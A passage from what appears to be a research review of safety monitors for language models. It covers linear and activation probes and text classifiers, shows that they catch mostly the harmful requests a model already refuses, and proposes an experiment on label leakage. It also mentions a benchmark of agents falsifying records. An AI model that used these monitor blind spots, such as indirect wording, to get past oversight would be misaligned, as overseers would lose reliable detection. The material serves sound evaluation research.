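Other probes do less well in this comparison. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 models on harmful and harmless requests with new wordings, persuasive framings and jailbreak-style disguises. One of their monitors was Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of harmful and of harmless prompts. On every model, a classifier based on word frequencies was better than the original Latent Guard at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. Linear probes that read the end of the request did about as well as classifiers using sentence embeddings from a small, separate language model. The advantage of such a probe over a text classifier is that it takes little compute, since it doesn't seem to detect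 anything extra.

In some studies, the probe could only have detected information in the text. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, probed the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of another model's actions, Gemini's. The probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. It had no access to Gemini's activations, so it can't have detected Gemini's intentions directly and must have relied on the records. It may still be useful for auditing, but with a threshold set for 1% false alarms on neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the records with falsification.

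### Probes that detect refusals

Clean splits also don't solve the problem, raised earlier, that a probe may mostly detect upcoming refusals. Suppose the model refuses 98% of harmful prompts, the probe catches 99% of those, and its overall recall is 98%. Its recall $r$ on the prompts that the model answers then follows from

$$0.98 = 0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02\,r$$

which gives $r = 0.49$. The probe misses about half of the harmful prompts that get an answer. Overall recall is almost useless for finding this out. If the probe caught none of the answered prompts, its overall recall would still be 97%, and if it caught all of them, it would be 99%.

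Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the two recalls separately. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public datasets and used blunt, direct and indirect versions of each. A request counted as answered if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne tested each monitor on the indirect versions, using a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts.

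| Monitor | Input | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |

The three activation monitors had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.92 on these requests, but they rarely catch the requests that matter most, which AUROC does not show.

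The table doesn't prove that the probes detect refusals, because the last four monitors never read Gemma's activations and they also do worse on the requests that Gemma answers. Karne's explanation is that both the model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so both fail on the same indirect requests. But in Gemma's activations, answered requests scored much lower for harm than refused ones at every level of bluntness.

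Mishra and colleagues found a way to separate the two explanations, using prompts that one model refuses and another answers. Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts on which they disagree. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that A's probe gives a higher score to a random prompt that A refused than to a random prompt that A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B and its own probe. The statistic is

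$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both probes detect only the harm in the text, they rank these prompts the same way. B answered the prompts that A refused, so a ranking that gives $\pi_{AB} = 0.6$ must give $\pi_{BA} = 0.4$, and the statistic is zero. If each probe follows its own model's refusals, both probabilities are above 0.5 and the statistic is positive. For comparison, scoring prompts by the probability that a model's reply starts with a typical refusal phrase gives a statistic of 0.45 to 0.49.

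The result depended on which token the probe read. At the last token of the user's request, the probe's scores were largely independent of each model's refusals, but the probe caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused. At the last token before the reply, the scores closely followed the model's decision. The probe caught 44% of harmful prompts there, while the model refused 32%, when both flagged the same number of harmless prompts.

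Part of the 12-point gain comes from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so some of the prompts they counted as answered had received evasive or differently worded refusals. Even at face value, the gain is compatible with low recall on answered prompts. Of every 100 harmful prompts, the model refused 32 and answered 68. If the monitor flagged all 32 refused prompts, it flagged only 12 of the 68 answered ones, or 18%.

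A monitor that detects near-refusals can still be useful, because it catches some prompts that the model nearly refused but answered. It can't catch requests that the model answers without coming close to refusing. An operator who wants protection against those should measure recall on them directly, which takes planning. In the example with a 98% refusal rate, the model answers only 20 of 1,000 harmful test prompts, so the standard error of the 49% estimate is 11 points. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 400 answered prompts, which requires 20,000 harmful prompts. Indirectly worded requests, like those in Karne's study, would probably require far fewer prompts, since Gemma answered more than half of them.

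### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have directly measured how much a safety probe's score rises when the language model has trained on the test labels. Zolfaghari's study of honesty probes comes closest, since it fine-tuned and probed models on the same questions. But the examples in each class came from a different fine-tuned copy of the model, and the study doesn't compare seen questions with comparable fresh ones. Zolfaghari shuffled the labels only after fine-tuning, and the AUROC fell to about 0.50. Like the control that Zhang and colleagues ran, this test can't detect labels that are already in the activations. Dankers and Titov showed that probes can recover false training labels from small language models, but they didn't measure how this affects a safety monitor's reported accuracy.

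A suitable experiment would need an open model of moderate size and 4,000 human-labelled prompts. The task should be hard enough that a probe is right on only about 85% of new prompts, because leakage can't raise measured accuracy by more than the probe's true error rate.

1. Put related prompts into groups, and divide the groups at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on A and another on B, teaching each to refuse the harmful prompts. Save both copies after one, three and ten epochs.
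3. For each copy, run five-fold cross-validation of a probe on the half that the copy trained on. Use the same probes to score the other half.
4. Compare the two results for each prompt. Every prompt is seen for one copy and fresh for the other, so differences in difficulty cancel out.
5. Repeat the procedure with 10% of the fine-tuning labels wrong, and again with coin-flip labels.

If the two results differ for 10% of prompts, the standard error of the average difference is about half a percentage point, or somewhat more if prompts are related. The coin-flip version should produce the largest gap, so it checks that the experiment works. Running all three versions with both full fine-tuning and a method that trains only a few added weights takes 12 fine-tuning runs, and doing this for three random divisions takes 36. The researchers should also report recall at a 1% false positive rate,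 with the threshold set on seen prompts, because the error in that recall could be much larger than the error in accuracy.

If the gap after one epoch were well under a point, a team with very few labels might reasonably accept some overlap. If it were five or ten points, a cross-validated score from a pipeline like the team's would be little help in predicting how the monitor will perform.
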